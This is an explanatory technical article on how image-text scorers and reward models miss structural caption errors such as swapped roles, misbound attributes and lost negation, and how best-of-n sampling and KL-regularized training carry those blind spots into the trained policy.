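# How a Reward Model's Representational Limits Become Limits of the Trained Policy

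## Scorers, policies and errors of structure

In many AI systems, a model produces an output, a second program gives it a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. For example, a model that captions photographs might be given one of a dog chasing a cat. It might correctly write "a dog chases a cat". It might instead write "a cat chases a dog", which has the right animals and verb but swaps the roles. A mistake like this, with the right elements in the wrong arrangement, is a *structural error*. Or it might write "a dog sleeps", which describes a different scene. If the scoring program gives "a dog sleeps" a low score and the other two captions the same high score, training will make "a dog sleeps" rare. The effect on the swapped caption is harder to predict, because it scores as well as the correct one.

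### From scores to behaviour

In machine learning, the caption writer is called a *policy*, meaning a model viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input. For this photograph, it might give 60% probability to the right caption, 20% to the swapped one and 20% to the one about the sleeping dog. The program that gives each caption a numerical score is the *scorer*. Some scorers are reward models, networks that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Others measure how well a text matches an image, grade a translation or apply a hand-written rule.

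In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a batch of captions, the scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the policy's parameters to make captions with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers of chat assistants use a version in which the scores are based on human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps, which are training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences to train a reward model, and optimizing the language model against that reward model.

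In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n captions and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) lists it beside reinforcement learning as a common way to optimize a policy, and one can calculate its effect by hand. When n = 2, the system returns the sleeping-dog caption only if the policy writes it twice, which happens 4% of the time. The other 96% goes to the two captions with the high score. If the system breaks ties at random, they split it three to one, as before, so the right caption gets 72% and the swapped one gets 24%. As n grows, these figures approach 75% and 25%.

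So the swapped caption has become more common, although the scorer never rated it above the right one. Wrong captions overall have become less common, falling from 40% to 25%. An *equal-score group* is a set of outputs to which the scorer gives the same score, and the *error share* is the fraction of the policy's probability that lies on structurally wrong outputs. The error share rose from 20% to 25% over all captions but stayed at 25% within the equal-score group.

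Developers who use reinforcement learning often add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Razin, Wang and colleagues note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that it helps to preserve abilities the model acquired earlier. It can also preserve bad habits. When two captions have equal scores, only the penalty affects their relative probabilities, and it pulls them towards the reference policy's proportions. If the policy started with one swapped caption for every three correct ones, nothing pushes it away from that ratio.

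### Right parts, wrong arrangement

The errors discussed here are of four kinds, all illustrated by test captions from *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023). A relation error is a mistake about who does what to whom or where things are, such as "a cat chasing a dog" for the photograph above, or left for right. A binding error attaches a property to the wrong object, so that "an orange cat and a brown dog" becomes a brown cat and an orange dog. A negation error loses or misplaces a negation, so that "a cat that is not yawning" becomes a yawning cat. An order error reverses a sequence of events, so that "a person before opening an umbrella" is confused with "a person after opening an umbrella".

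Binding has the most exact definition. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) distinguishes recognizing concepts from recognizing objects. A scorer recognizes concepts if, for any scene, it scores every property that is present above any absent property of the same type. It recognizes objects if it scores every combination of properties that is present above any combination that is absent. For a picture of an orange cat and a brown dog, for example, it must score "orange cat" above "brown cat". Binding requires both abilities. A scorer that recognizes only concepts can identify the properties in a picture but can't reliably tell which belong together.

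Researchers often compare such a scorer to a bag of words, a method that represents a text by its word counts. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reports that CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, cannot identify the correct order of the parts of a relation. Word counts are identical for "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog", so a scorer built on them must give both the same score. Adding "not" to a caption does change the counts, so a bag of words can register that a negation is present and still miss what is negated.

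The two chasing captions form a *near-miss pair*, meaning that they differ in one structural feature and only one of them is right. Some benchmarks consist almost entirely of such pairs. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes one called Winoground, in which each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in different orders. Models of CLIP's type match the captions to the images only slightly better than chance. A *blind spot* is a difference that matters to people but changes the score little or not at all. Experimenters look for blind spots with a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they change a single feature and measure how much the score changes.

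### Why a scorer misses a difference

Equal scores for a near-miss pair do not reveal their own cause, and the cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the scorer.

Most neural scorers first turn their input into a representation, a list of numbers, and compute the score from it. The information needed to score correctly may be missing from that list. CLIP makes one list for the image and one for the caption, and its score is the similarity of the two. *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that this compression need not preserve which object fills which role. If both chasing captions end up as practically the same list, no later step can separate them. CLIP comes close to that for some relations. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) swapped subject and object in short captions such as "cat on mat" and trained a classifier on CLIP's caption lists. It told originals from swaps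 57.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A repair then has to change the representation itself, which one could do by retraining the encoder with swapped captions as wrong answers or by changing how it condenses a sentence. Garg and Shani found the relation word almost perfectly identifiable at its own position inside the network but largely lost in the summary of the whole caption. Averaging over the words did not recover it, so a better summary would need a more sophisticated method.

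In other cases, the representation contains the difference but the score does not use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found this for attributes such as colour in computer-generated scenes. Simple classifiers could identify each object's attribute with at least 95% accuracy from the image embedding alone or the caption embedding alone. But when CLIP's own score was used to choose between the correct caption and one with swapped attributes, accuracy was about chance. The image and text encoders both represent which attribute belongs to which object, but their representations of this are not aligned. This is probably because CLIP can mostly satisfy its training objective by matching the objects and attributes present, so training does not push the encoders to agree on which attribute belongs to which object.

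Here the repair is small. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained one linear map to apply to the caption list before the comparison. The map has about 590,000 parameters, against 428 million in the full model. On one set of scenes, it raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 58% to 95%. On the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, the same method raised a smaller CLIP model's accuracy from 62% to 74%. The adjusted models became slightly worse at classifying single objects. Such a map could do little for a difference that the lists hardly contain. Both findings concern CLIP, so it seems that the same scorer can miss roles because the information is nearly gone, and can also miss colours even when the lists contain the information.

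Even when a score reflects the difference, another feature can outweigh it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a reward model for chat answers. A correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding seven words of padding to the end of the false sentence then raised its score to 4.66, a gain of 0.19 compared with the 0.01 lost through the error. The error here is a wrong word rather than a wrong arrangement, but the arithmetic would be the same for either. Padding also affects image-text scores. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that CLIP-type models retrieved images less well when filler sentences pushed the informative part of a caption further back.

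In this case, the balance needs to change. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model that picked the correct answer 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 42.4% of the time when the wrong answer was longer or more richly formatted. They then reweighted the training examples and trained again. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style favoured the wrong answer, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it favoured the correct one, and barely moved where the styles matched, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a scorer cannot separate the two chasing captions, reweighting would remove a bias, but the captions would still tie.

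Score comparisons alone can reveal only part of this. *RightDiff* (2026), describing the same benchmark, separates insensitivity to subtle differences of content from susceptibility to style. An experimenter can detect susceptibility by holding the content fixed and varying length or formatting. Insensitivity produces a tie, but the tie is the same whether the scorer's representation lacks the relevant information or contains it and the score doesn't use it. Distinguishing these two cases requires training a classifier on the representation, as Garg and Shani did, and as Koishigarina and colleagues did.

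### What can become of the policy

All the evidence above is about scorers. It does not establish whether a policy makes more structural errors after training against one. The share of these errors can rise, fall or stay the same.

The error stays when the scores provide no training signal. If the caption writer produces only the right caption and the swapped one, and both score the same, neither is above average, so training favors neither. Scoring the right caption slightly higher may not help much either. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

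The error share can fall despite a blind spot if the errors are correlated with something the scorer does detect. For example, the policy's swapped captions may also tend to be clumsy, and the scorer may penalize clumsiness. The share can rise by the same mechanism. Suppose the photograph shows a cat chasing a dog, and the scorer gives a small bonus to familiar descriptions. "A dog chases a cat" then scores higher than the correct caption. Optimization can strongly amplify such side preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a language model trained against a reward model that favored length produced answers substantially longer than those in the reward model's training data. The overall share can also rise without any bonus, as the worked example with best-of-n shows, simply because other kinds of wrong caption disappear.

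Which of these happens depends largely on the starting policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a scorer's errors can be harmful, benign or beneficial for policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, in a simplified setting with a single input. A wrong score has a negligible effect if the starting policy almost never produces the output, so the tie does little harm to a caption writer that hardly ever swaps roles. A beneficial error is an undeservedly low score for a mediocre output. For example, "Two animals" is a true but vague caption. If it earns a middling score, a policy that writes it often can keep doing so for a long time, while a scorer that underrates it helps the policy move to a better caption sooner. These categories describe progress in overall quality, though, so an error that is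 benign by that standard could still leave every swapped caption in place.

To find out what happened in a given case, we need to measure the share of errors before and after optimization, on the same inputs, with something other than the scorer, because the scorer gives the swapped caption full marks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a separate measure of this kind, a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement and supplied the labels for training smaller reward models. Optimizing a policy against one of the smaller models kept raising that model's score, while the gold score rose and then fell. In this set-up, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy.

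A metric that resembles the scorer is little better than the scorer itself for evaluating the output. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used COMET, a learned metric, to choose among 20 candidate translations from English into Chinese. The COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell from 44.46 to 40.21. They also found that metrics that correlate with the one used to choose translations overrate the chosen translations too. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) guards against this by choosing with one metric and judging with five others, plus human evaluation for one language pair.

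Even an independent measure can miss structural errors if it measures only general quality. In the best-of-n example, wrong captions fell from 40% to 25% overall, while swapped captions rose from 20% to 25%. Evaluators therefore have to count structural errors separately. A person can look at the photograph and check who is chasing whom, and where a computer generated the scene, a program can check the caption against the scene's description. The count is most useful when it covers both the whole output and the equal-score groups. In the example, the share of swapped captions within the group does not change, which shows that the policy writes "a cat chases a dog" more often only because it has stopped writing about sleeping dogs.

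## What image-text scorers fail to tell apart

CLIP is a dual encoder, meaning it computes its two lists of numbers with separate neural networks, an image encoder for the picture and a text encoder for the caption. Each list is a vector, with 512 entries in the smaller versions. CLIP rescales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

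The design makes search efficient because a search engine can compute the vectors of a million pictures once, store them, and compare each new query with all of them by simple arithmetic. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) gives this as the reason dual encoders remain in use, although models that process picture and text together can answer harder questions. The drawback is that neither encoder has access to the other's input, so the text encoder must condense a caption without information about which details will matter for the picture.

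### Why matching words is enough

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, in batches of 32,768. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch, nearly all of which describe something else. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, encoding the words "dog" and "cat" can be enough to distinguish the right caption from captions about kitchens and beaches.

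The simplest encoder of that kind would be a bag of words, which gives a caption and its swap the same score with every picture. Lo (2026) gives a more general bound in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*. The difference in score between a caption and its swap cannot exceed the distance between their vectors, however good the image encoder is.

Lo also calculates how little extra loss such an encoder has in training, using a simplified objective in which each picture comes with its right caption and one wrong one. Let π be the fraction of wrong captions that contain the same words as the right one. A scorer that ignores pairing then has a loss at most π × log 2 higher than one that gets pairing right, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as unrelated captions become easier to reject. If one wrong caption in 10,000 contains the same words as the right one, the main term is about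 0.00007, while pure guessing has a loss of 0.69. Even if a scorer gets every pairing backwards, its loss is higher than a correct scorer's by only about π times the average score margin. So training exerts almost no pressure towards the right pairing.

### Results on near-miss pairs

Among the early tests of CLIP, from 2022 and 2023, one in *ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) had an especially clear control. Each generated picture of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders came with a correct description, such as "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder", and a wrong one with "right" in place of "left". Six versions of CLIP scored between 43% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. In the control task, the wrong description named an object that was not in the scene, and the same models scored between 90% and 96%. Results were similar when the models had to choose between two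 pictures for one description. CLIP could evidently process these artificial scenes but failed on the spatial relation.

The 2022 paper that likened CLIP to a bag of words applied the idea to real photographs in its ARO (attributes, relations and order) benchmark. In tests by Koishigarina and colleagues, a small CLIP model chose the right caption 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, both when the wrong caption swapped attributes and when it swapped the two things in a relation.

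Wrong captions made by shuffling words can sound odd, so a model might reject them without using the picture. SugarCrepe (2023) therefore uses more fluent wrong captions, which people filtered. Its 7,511 trials cover added, replaced and swapped elements. The same CLIP model scored 73% on additions and 80% on replacements, but 62% on swaps, where both captions contain the same elements.

Each Winoground item has two pictures and two captions, so guessing succeeds less often. To pass in the image-to-text direction, a model must pick the right caption for both pictures, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. To pass in both directions, it must score both correct pairings above both incorrect ones, which random scores achieve about 17% of the time. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports Winoground scores of 20% to 33% for a set of models, including recent ones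 trained specifically to handle structure.

Delisle and Perona argue that even these scores may overstate the models' ability. Winoground's pictures came from a photo library, so the two pictures in an item usually differ in setting, layout and much else. Across earlier benchmarks of this type, 97% of pixels differ on average. Their benchmark, CompoSET, contains 1,776 edited versions of 80 generated but realistic scenes. Each edit changes one thing, such as the colour of a tin or which person is doing what, and only 8% of pixels change on average. All 22 dual encoders they tested scored at or below chance.

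A model can score below chance without having the pairings backwards. Suppose a scorer gives "a red tin" 0.30 and "a blue tin" 0.29 for both versions of a scene. On a test with one picture and two captions, it would be right half the time. On CompoSET, it picks "red" for both pictures and fails every such item. A scorer that can't tell the pictures apart but slightly prefers one caption therefore gets 0% rather than the 25% expected by chance. This pattern is likely when the pictures are nearly identical.

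How much each test matters depends on the model being trained. When a scorer rewards a captioner, it compares many captions with one picture, as SugarCrepe does. When it rewards an image generator, it compares many pictures with one prompt, which is closer to the text-to-image half of CompoSET.

### Negation

NegBench tests negation in two ways. One task offers four captions for a picture, some of which say that an object is absent, and a random guess is right 25% of the time. The other is an image search with queries like "a dog but not on grass". *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) compared searches with and without the negated part on photographs from the standard COCO collection. CLIP's first result was the labelled answer for 29.8% of ordinary queries and 25.0% of negated ones. SigLIP 2, an encoder from 2025, did better on both but dropped further, from 43.4% to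 32.0%.

These search figures are less reliable than they look. NegBench labels only one picture as correct for each query, but Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that many other pictures in the collection also satisfy it. They had a large vision-language model judge the results instead. CLIP's first result matched the query apart from the exclusion in 47.2% of cases, and it also lacked the excluded object in 40.3% of all cases. The excluded object was therefore absent from about 85% of the results that otherwise matched. This is only limited evidence that CLIP handles negation, since most photographs lack any given object, but it does show that much of the low score comes from ordinary search failures.

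### Seen and unseen pairings

Developers have raised CLIP's benchmark scores by training it further on captions with swapped words. According to *Half-Truths*, the best resulting models average 56% to 58% over a large set of structural benchmarks, versus 52% for the original CLIP. All of these models were trained on COCO, and several of the benchmarks take their images from COCO or a related collection.

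Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, tested whether CLIP models learn to bind attributes to objects or merely memorize particular pairings. They built synthetic test sets in which all, some or none of the object-attribute pairings had appeared in training. Accuracy fell steadily from the fully seen to the fully unseen sets for all nine CLIP models. On ARO's attribute test, 79.8% of the pairings in correct captions also occur in COCO, but only 41.8% of those in the swapped captions do. A model trained on COCO can therefore often pick the right caption without using the picture, because "brown dog" is familiar and "brown sky" is not. When Peng and colleagues kept only the items without this imbalance, the ranking of the models changed. Accuracy also dropped from seen to unseen pairings on two other benchmarks, though with more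 noise.

Similarly, Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map reached 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps when trained on COCO, but only 68% when trained on a different collection of web captions. Some of the gain therefore remains without COCO, but some may depend on it.

### The argument that no such scorer can exist

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that a better dual encoder could not fix all these failures. They assume perfect encoders that can place every image and caption anywhere on the unit sphere, and ask whether any placement meets four conditions.

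- **Content.** A picture is more similar to the name of an object it contains than to the name of one it lacks. Pictures of the same object with different colours or positions are more similar to each other than to pictures of other objects.
- **Binding.** A picture of a red car is more similar to "red" than a picture of a black car is. A red car with a black ball must not have the same vector as a black car with a red ball.
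- **Space.** Different positions and relations have different vectors, and pictures that share a position or relation are more similar than pictures that do not.
- **Negation.** "Not a chair" is less similar to "a chair" than any other text is, and a picture of a chair is less similar to "not a chair" than to other texts. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more similar to each other than "a chair" and "a penguin" are, because many pictures satisfy both negations.

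The argument against binding has three steps. Take a picture of a car and a ball. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector v that is as similar as possible to the vectors for car and ball and as dissimilar as possible to those for all other objects. With S for the sum of all the object vectors, this means maximizing

v · (2 car + 2 ball − S).

They assume S is close to zero, since vectors scattered evenly in many dimensions should roughly cancel. The best v then points along car + ball, which gives the lemma that the vector for two objects is the rescaled sum of their individual vectors.

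The content condition requires the vector for a red car to stay close to the vector for a car, and the binding condition requires it to shift slightly towards the word "red". Kang and colleagues write the red car as (1 − δ) car + p red, where δ is small. The number p depends only on δ and on the angle between the object and the colour, so it is the same for cars and balls if "red" is equally typical of both. The colour black has its own number, q, determined in the same way.

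Adding the two objects gives, before rescaling,

(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p red + q black.

Exchanging the colours gives exactly the same expression, so the two pictures have the same vector and no caption can separate them.

The arguments about space and negation also start from the content condition. For space, Kang and colleagues compare one picture with two others, the first sharing an object's position and the second sharing a relation. The content condition fixes most of each vector, and in the remaining part, the picture can become more similar to one of the others only by becoming equally less similar to the other. For negation, they derive that the vector for "not a chair" must be the exact opposite of the vector for "a chair". Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are exactly as similar as "a chair" and "a penguin", although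 the negated phrases should be more similar.

The abstract claims that no CLIP-like space can satisfy any two of the four conditions together, but the body argues only that a space satisfying the content condition cannot satisfy any of the others. This leaves open whether a space that fails the content condition could combine, for example, binding with spatial relations. The narrower result would still matter if it held, because a scorer that cannot recognize objects would be of little use.

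### Where the proof depends on its assumptions

The step that sets S to zero is doubtful, because vectors in random directions do not cancel when added. A hundred unit vectors at right angles have a sum of length 10, while 2 car + 2 ball has a length of about 2.8. The sum would be exactly zero if the vectors formed a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Kang and colleagues assume a regular simplex in their argument about negation, but they also cite measurements showing that CLIP's real vectors are spread very unevenly.

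The lemma nevertheless describes CLIP fairly well. Uselis and colleagues approximated the vectors of two-object scenes by adding one vector per object. The sums accounted for 90% to 92% of the variation in the vectors for captions and 75% to 84% in those for one set of pictures.

Such sums can still preserve binding, however. The vectors for (red car) + (black ball) and (black car) + (red ball) differ as long as the vector for "red car" is not just the sum of the vectors for "red" and "car". Binding disappears only if each colour shifts every object in the same direction, which is an assumption about the encoder. Kang and colleagues tested this assumption by adding random noise to the vectors, and the two scenes still had a similarity of about 1. Random noise is a weak test because an encoder trained to bind would produce systematic differences. Their binding condition also requires only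 that the similarity be below 1, which even a little noise achieves.

Lo restated the conditions on content and binding more explicitly and proved that vectors can satisfy both, in as few as 2k dimensions for scenes with k objects. Any impossibility result therefore needs an extra assumption. Lo also measured the text encoders of 18 deployed models. Search requires captions with similar meanings to stay close together, which limits how far apart a caption and its swapped version can be. The models used only 25% to 35% of the distance this limit allows.

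Uselis and colleagues trained dual encoders that do bind properties to objects, which shows that one vector per scene can be enough. They used artificial scenes of up to two objects and tested only on objects whose combination of properties had never occurred in training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy was below chance when training covered 30% of them and nearly perfect at 40%. In the models that succeeded, the vector for an object behaved like a product of the vectors for its properties, and a product, unlike a sum, can be different for every combination. Their main experiments used symbolic descriptions instead of pictures, so it isn't clear how much data a model would need for photographs.

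Lo finds a limit for encoders that build the vector of a nested description by repeatedly combining the vectors of its parts. If each level combines b parts, the difference a swap makes is 2/b^D after D levels. In 512 dimensions with b = 2, this difference is too small to distinguish from noise beyond about two levels, and ordinary sentences can have more levels than that. Other types of encoder might avoid this limit.

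The negation argument requires more than a search engine needs. A search engine has to rank pictures without chairs above pictures with chairs, but the argument also requires "not a chair" to be less similar to "a chair" than every other text in the language is. An earlier version, in Brody's *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023), was stricter still. It required every true description to have similarity exactly 1 and every false one exactly −1. Brody derived a contradiction from this requirement and left open what happens when it is relaxed.

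Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues separately sketch a proof that no single vector can score all pictures without cats above all pictures with cats by a fixed margin. They show that the lowest score among the cat-free pictures cannot be above zero and treat this as a contradiction, which leaves a gap in the proof because the cat pictures can score below zero. For example, a vector pointing directly away from "cat" could give them −0.5 and leave unrelated pictures near 0.

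Their own method suggests that one vector can represent a negated query, though a language model interprets the "not". The language model splits a query such as "a dog but not on grass" into the wanted and unwanted parts, CLIP encodes both, and a formula combines the results into one new vector that points towards the dog and away from the grass. The score is still a cosine similarity between two single vectors. With this change, SigLIP 2's success on negated COCO queries rose from 32.0% to 43.3%, almost exactly its figure for ordinary queries.

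### A scorer that keeps more than one vector

Kang and colleagues thought the single vector was the problem, so they designed a scorer that keeps many. CLIP's encoders compute a vector for every small patch of the picture and every word or word fragment of the caption before they produce their summaries. The scorer compares each text vector with each patch vector and arranges the similarities in a table, called a dense cosine similarity map. Words like "left of" and "not" match no particular patch, so the scorer replaces their rows with fixed patterns, one for each meaning. A small neural network then learns to compute a score from the table.

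Kang and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent. The dense maps use the CLIP model in the third column. SigLIP is the predecessor of SigLIP 2.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | SigLIP | Dense maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of simple shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 39.9 |
| Attributes in photographs (ARO) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 48.4 | 68.1 |
| Positions of objects (What'sUp) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 63.7 |
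| Negation in captions (NegBench, COCO) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 26.3 | 48.6 |

The largest gain is in judging positions, probably because the table preserves where each patch was. The fixed patterns account for part of this gain. In a version trained on synthetic pictures, accuracy on What'sUp was 62.6% with them and 48.6% without. However, the method reduced accuracy at naming flowers from 67.7% to 43.7%, and long natural captions remained difficult. On one set of SugarCrepe swaps, the score rose only from 60.2% to 63.8%, even after a language model had simplified the captions.

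### Missing or merely unused

Koishigarina and colleagues repaired colour binding almost completely in artificial scenes by applying a linear map to CLIP's vectors. This worked because the vectors already contained the pairings of colour and object. The map is a re-projection, so the result counts against Kang and colleagues' conclusion from their proof that no retraining or re-projection of CLIP's vectors could repair them.

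Further experiments by Koishigarina and colleagues support this. They made crowded pictures of green spheres and red cubes and added a single red sphere to half of them. Every picture contained both colours and both shapes, so the red sphere could be detected only by its combination of colour and shape. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture, while CLIP's own caption scores stayed at chance. They also compared the directions that encode each object's colour in image vectors and in text vectors. The similarity between the two sets was 0.09–0.20, and the linear map raised it to 0.65–0.78.

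Classifiers like these can recover information that a scorer could not easily use, so their results need to be compared with controls. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to represent colours without linking them to objects, a classifier could still recover an object's colour 66% of the time from pictures and 85% from text, compared with 12% by guessing. With CLIP's own vectors, accuracy was 95% or more. The comparison supports their conclusion, but 85% accuracy without a control would have been weak evidence.

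The evidence on negation is less complete. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 captions, had a language model negate each one, and trained a classifier on the internal state of CLIP's text encoder to tell originals from negations, which it did with at least 99% accuracy. However, the classifier may have only detected words like "no" and "without", which is possible even with a bag of words, so the result does not show that CLIP represents what the "no" applies to.

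Their second experiment is more informative. The classifier defines a direction inside the encoder that separates negated captions from the others, and they shifted the encoder's internal state along it while it processed 900 short negated queries. The share of queries with a correct first result rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by the largest vision-language model they used. A version of CLIP retrained on 12 million examples with negation reached 53.1%. So CLIP contains some information about negation that its normal score underuses, though nearly half of the first results were still wrong.

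Image-text scorers seem to do worse on relations between objects. Kang and colleagues trained a small network to score positions in What'sUp from CLIP's two summary vectors. It scored 25.4%, while guessing would score 25%. Koishigarina and colleagues found that their map improved spatial accuracy when its training included spatial examples and otherwise left it unchanged, which suggests that the summaries keep some spatial information. But the dense maps did far better with the same encoders, which fits Garg and Shani's finding that the summary of a caption largely loses the relation word.

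### From pairs to policies

In these tests, the experimenter rather than a policy supplies both captions, and accuracy measures only how often the right one scores higher. The 62% on SugarCrepe's swaps could come from a scorer whose small differences between swapped captions are mostly noise, or from one that always scores the more familiar wording higher, if that wording happens to be right 62% of the time. Training against the noisy scorer would push a captioner towards the right wording slightly more often than the wrong one. If the scorer favored familiar wording, training would push the captioner towards "a dog chases a cat" whatever the picture showed.

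## What optimization does to outputs with equal or nearly equal scores

How often a trained captioner writes each of two captions depends on the scorer's preference between them, the strength of the KL penalty, and how common each caption was before training. An exact formula combines all three for a fully optimized policy. If training stops earlier, the frequencies can differ from what the formula gives.

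### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one photograph. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes caption y, π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability, and r(y) the score. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sums run over all captions. The first sum is the average score, the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into

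J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Dividing it by their total, Z, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

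This result is older than language models trained on human preferences, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw out what it implies for pairs of outputs. In the ratio of two probabilities, Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β].

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two captions keep the odds they had under the reference policy. This holds for every β, so weakening the penalty does not change those odds. Optimization multiplies the probability of every caption in an equal-score group by the same factor, so the fraction of the group's probability on captions with errors stays the same.

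Before optimization, the captioner wrote the right caption 60% of the time, the swapped one 20% and the one about the sleeping dog 20%. With scores of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes them 72.5%, 24.2% and 3.3% of the time. The right caption is still three times as common as the swapped one. As β approaches zero, these percentages approach 75%, 25% and 0%, which are also the limits for best-of-n sampling.

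In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls this limit the filtered model, which is the reference policy restricted to outputs that pass. Without a penalty, other policies can match its average score. A policy that always writes "a cat chases a dog" scores as well as one that always writes "a dog chases a cat", and so does every mixture of the two. Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy's proportions, whether or not they are good.

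### How errors spread without a reward

Optimization changes how often the policy produces each group of equally scored outputs, but not the share of errors within each group. Suppose a captioner writes plain captions 80% of the time and detailed ones 20%, and that 5% of the plain captions and 30% of the detailed ones contain a structural error. The overall error share is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 10%.

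Now suppose the scorer gives every detailed caption one point more than every plain one, whether or not it contains an error, and β = 0.5. Optimization multiplies the odds of a detailed caption by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which raises detailed captions from 20% to 65% of the output. Because errors don't affect the score, the error rates stay at 5% for plain captions and 30% for detailed ones. But the overall error share becomes 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.30, or about 21%, roughly double the original 10%.

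If the error rates were reversed, with 30% of plain captions wrong and 5% of detailed ones, the same training would reduce the overall share of wrong captions from 25% to about 14%. Whether the error share rises or falls depends on whether errors are more common among high-scoring or low-scoring outputs. As 1/β increases, the error share changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and error under the optimal policy for that β. A developer can therefore estimate the initial direction before training by sampling captions from the reference policy, sorting them by score and counting the errors at each level.

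The effect can be large when the scorer gives only a pass or a fail. If the reference policy passes a fraction A of the time, the optimal policy's odds of passing are A/(1 − A) × exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that reaching a pass rate of 90% takes β = 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. Suppose a quarter of the passing captions have their roles swapped. When the pass rate rises from 10% to 90%, swapped captions that pass rise from 2.5% to 22.5% of all output, and a developer who tracks only the pass rate won't see that increase.

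### When the scores differ slightly

Real scorers rarely give two different captions exactly the same score. If the right caption scores higher than the swapped one by δ, the formula multiplies the odds in its favor by exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that factor is again about 7.4, and an initial 30% error rate within the pair falls to about 5.5%. If the swapped caption scores higher by the same amount, the error rate rises to about 76%.

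Whether two scores count as nearly equal therefore depends on β. A gap of a tenth of β changes the odds by only about 10%. But GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting, and at that value a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the two were equally likely before optimization. Even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. When the penalty is weak, score differences too small to see on a graph can still determine which output the policy produces in almost every case.

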